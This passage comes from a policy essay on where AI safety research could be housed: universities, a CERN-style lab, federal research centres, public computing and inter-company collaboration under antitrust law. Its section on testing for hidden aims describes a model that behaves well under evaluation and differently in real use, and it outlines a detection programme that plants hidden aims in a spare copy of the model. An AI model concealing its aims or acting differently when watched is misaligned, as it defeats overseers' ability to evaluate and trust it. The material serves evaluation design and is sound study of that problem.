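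Another difference is that MIT and Stanford had defence laboratories to give up, while no university owns a frontier AI developer. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the ideas behind large language models may have come from academic laboratories, but argue that the data, computing power and talent have since moved to companies. They think universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and instead judge the quality of research, track where results come from and whether others can reproduce them, and act as a counterweight to private interests.

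The comparison is weakest in that universities were giving up research when they separated from their defence laboratories, whereas the question in AI is whether anyone can build it up outside the companies. The 1940s are a better precedent. The government created MIT's radar laboratory within a few years by paying for it, but it could do so because many of the scientists already worked at universities. A new AI laboratory would have to hire many of its people away from companies that pay more, and confidentiality agreements might prevent them from bringing what they know.

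On whether others would continue the work, the comparison holds well for capability research. The Instrumentation Laboratory's managers told MIT that industry would carry on with Poseidon without them, and if an AI company stopped training models, its rivals would likewise carry on. The AI case is harder in one way, because no single customer can end the development of frontier AI, whereas the Pentagon could have cancelled Poseidon.

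Safety research is different because if one company stops testing its own unreleased model, its competitors don't have the model and can't take over. A company that cuts its safety team could therefore leave a gap that nobody outside can fill.

### An international laboratory modelled on CERN

European governments set up CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for an equivalent for AI. In a plan for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Petropoulos and colleagues propose a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would study how models work inside, scale up promising methods, build applications and develop hardware.

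The laboratory would have two tracks. In one, programme directors would fund outside teams and have wide freedom to choose them, as directors do at DARPA. In the other, in-house teams would do the work that needs tight security or close cooperation. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada, and their representatives would have ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models.

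The main objection is that Europe can't catch up with much richer competitors. When the plan came out in early 2025, the American Stargate project had just announced an initial $100 billion for data centres, and Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion in a year. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively modest resources, had recently built strong models. They argue that progress now depended less on imitating huge amounts of human data and more on newer training methods, which gave latecomers a chance.

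That reply is better evidence that a latecomer can get close than that it can lead, because richer companies can use the same methods. It is more convincing for research on trustworthiness, where a laboratory could contribute without having the best model. A more practical difficulty is that earlier attempts at an AI version of CERN had no central headquarters, common budget or unified governance, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The Centre for Future Generations has suggested that RAISE, a European Union project to support AI in science, could become the research part of its proposed laboratory if it is designed well.

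Having many governments as sponsors would protect the laboratory from a quarrel with any one of them, which RAND achieved only gradually by finding other customers. But CERN can publish freely because few of its results have immediate commercial or military value. A powerful general-purpose model has both kinds of value, and the plan's tiers of membership are partly meant to protect sensitive technology. Because the plan promises both economic growth and safety, some members might care more about growth.

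Other proposals are closer to industry. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites Airbus as well as CERN as a precedent, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies among its four institutions. A laboratory modelled on Airbus would sell products, so it might face the same commercial pressure as its competitors.

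### A federal centre for AI, and public computing

Congress could house AI safety research outside the companies in an existing kind of institution, the federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). Gallo notes that Congress has already taken an interest in using the FFRDC as a model for running other federal laboratories. An agency could sponsor an FFRDC for AI safety if it first showed that neither the government nor the private sector could do the work as effectively, and that the agency had enough expertise to judge the results.

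Such a centre would be well placed to handle companies' confidential data, as existing FFRDCs do. The main objection is that it would depend on the government much as RAND once depended on the Air Force. If the Defense Department were the sponsor, the centre might end up studying how to use AI in weapons. One answer is for several civilian agencies to sponsor it together, as the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration already do with another centre. Shared sponsorship would make the centre harder to punish, though all the agencies answer to the same president.

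A university affiliated research centre would add students and could compete for other contracts more freely. The Defense Department also supervises these centres less closely than its FFRDCs, leaving much of the oversight to the part of the department that sponsors them. A university centre would give researchers somewhat more freedom, but it would again raise the question of whether students should work on results they can't publish. Neither kind of centre could force a company to share its model. The company would have to agree, or Congress would have to require it.

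Public computing for universities is a more modest idea. In Europe, the EuroHPC partnership between governments and companies runs shared supercomputers, and the AI Factories programme gives start-ups and academics access to computing power. The United States began piloting a similar programme, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024. A university group could use such a system to train its own models and repeat other people's experiments without a company's permission.

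Petropoulos and colleagues object that the AI Factories are too scattered and too small for frontier work, and have no targeted research strategy. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, took the opposite view in Research Professional News' *Cern for AI seen as a positive step* (2025). He thought the EU should make the most of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel" and think more about what extra capacity would achieve. Both have a point, because they have different aims. Public computing can't produce a frontier model at its present scale, but most published safety research didn't need one. Its more serious limit is that a supercomputer doesn't let anyone inspect a company's private model.

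### Safety research shared between companies

Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, would instead leave the research in the companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that competing developers test each other's models, report accidents and near misses to one another, share computing power for safety work and perhaps agree to pause. Companies have begun to do some of this. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public. Six large companies also share some safety information through a nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, though few details are public.

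The obstacle is competition (antitrust) law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. But they automatically condemn some, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Felstead thinks that joint testing and accident reports would probably survive the rule of reason. Agreeing to delay a model is riskier, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output.

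The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other developers then pause similar work. Felstead goes through their four versions:

- Each company decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so there is little legal risk.
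- The companies sign a contract to pause together. A court could well treat this as an illegal restriction on output.
- Each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails. This may still work like a joint restriction, though an independent auditor and fixed tests would help the companies defend it.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it don't break competition law.

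The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. Courts must judge such research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks many joint safety tests would qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so he suggests an exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. He also favours an exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, similar to one Congress passed for cybersecurity in 2015.

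Regulators could act faster than Congress by issuing guidance or by reviewing a specific plan at a company's request. The two federal competition agencies had guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. But guidance doesn't stop private parties from suing, and the next administration may enforce the law differently.

Felstead's proposal became a political issue in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been talking to both rivals about safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats,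 and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Schnabel and Crane (2026) also argued for such a bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, so that antitrust law would not discourage legitimate cooperation.

The main objection is that companies can use safety as an excuse to weaken competition. Some have asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when a society of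 engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

The antitrust objection is strong against a private agreement to slow down, but weaker against sharing test results. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber picked the experts, so their views may not represent the profession. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, independently reached a similar view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

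If they are right, companies can't blame competition law for most of the safety research they fail to share. A slowdown is the exception, and a legal requirement to slow down would be safer for the companies and easier for the public to check. Sharing between companies also doesn't help outsiders by itself, because two companies could find a serious fault in each other's models and both decide not to publish it.

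### Where to test a model for hidden aims

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new frontier model hides its aims, behaving well when it expects a check and differently when it doesn't. They might run the programme in four steps:

1. Give the model the same tasks in settings that look like a test and settings that look like real use, and compare its behaviour.
2. Examine its written reasoning and internal workings for signs of an aim it doesn't state.
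3. Repeat this on copies saved during training, to find out when the behaviour began.
4. Train a hidden aim into a spare copy on purpose, and see whether testers who don't know what it is can find it.

Testers need the last step to interpret a clean result. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden aim, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If testers find 80% of planted aims, a clean result cuts the chance to about 2%. If they find only 20%, it cuts the chance to about 8%, so they have learned very little. These figures assume that a planted aim is as hard to find as one that arose by accident, which may not be true.

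The table applies the programme to each of the four homes under present arrangements, and notes where a new law would make a difference.

| Home | What it could study | What it could publish | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Step 1 on the public version; all four steps on models it trains or, apart from step 3 in most cases, on models it can download | Everything, apart from details it judges dangerous | Its own experiments |
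| Independent institute | The same, plus whatever the developer agrees to show | Its own work freely; findings from inside a company with that company's redactions | Nothing at the company, unless its contract says so |
| Company | All four steps, on every version of its own model | Whatever its managers approve | The model's training or launch, if its managers agree |
| Government body | Unreleased models by agreement; all four steps if a law required access | Selected results, leaving out confidential or classified ones | Nothing at the company now; a launch if a law allowed it |

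A university would be the best place to invent the tests. Its researchers could plant aims in a downloadable model, publish the whole method and let others try to defeat it. They would still need access to a frontier model to check that the tests worked on it.

The company could run the full programme, but its staff would have the most to lose from a bad result, and nobody outside would know if they had stopped looking early. Outsiders could reduce this problem by choosing the aims planted in the model and keeping them secret from the company's testers. The company would then have a score for its testers that it could not easily raise by making the model more capable, and the outsiders could publish it without revealing how the model works.

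An institute with access to several companies could run the same tests on all their models and notice if one company's results looked unusually clean. A government body could do this too, and could make its access compulsory. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Compulsory testing would stop companies from withdrawing access, but it would not help if the government wanted the model for its own purposes and preferred not to delay it.

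### Where to train a new frontier model

A university could train small models and publish everything about them, including the data, but it could not pay for a frontier model. An independent institute could work on a slightly larger scale but would have the same difficulty. The money that Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero, for example, is under 1% of the European estimate for a CERN for AI. A university or institute could stop its own training at any time, but this would not affect the companies.

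A company can pay for the training and study the model at every stage, but it would publish little about how it did so, and stopping would give its competitors an advantage. A government laboratory could also train the model and study it at every stage if its legislature provided the money. It would have less need to sell the model, but the government would own a system it was also supposed to judge, and officials might keep the details secret for military reasons. A new public laboratory would also add a competitor to the race unless its members agreed not to advance the frontier. The protection would be greater if a separate agency, with its own budget and experts, had the power to halt the training.
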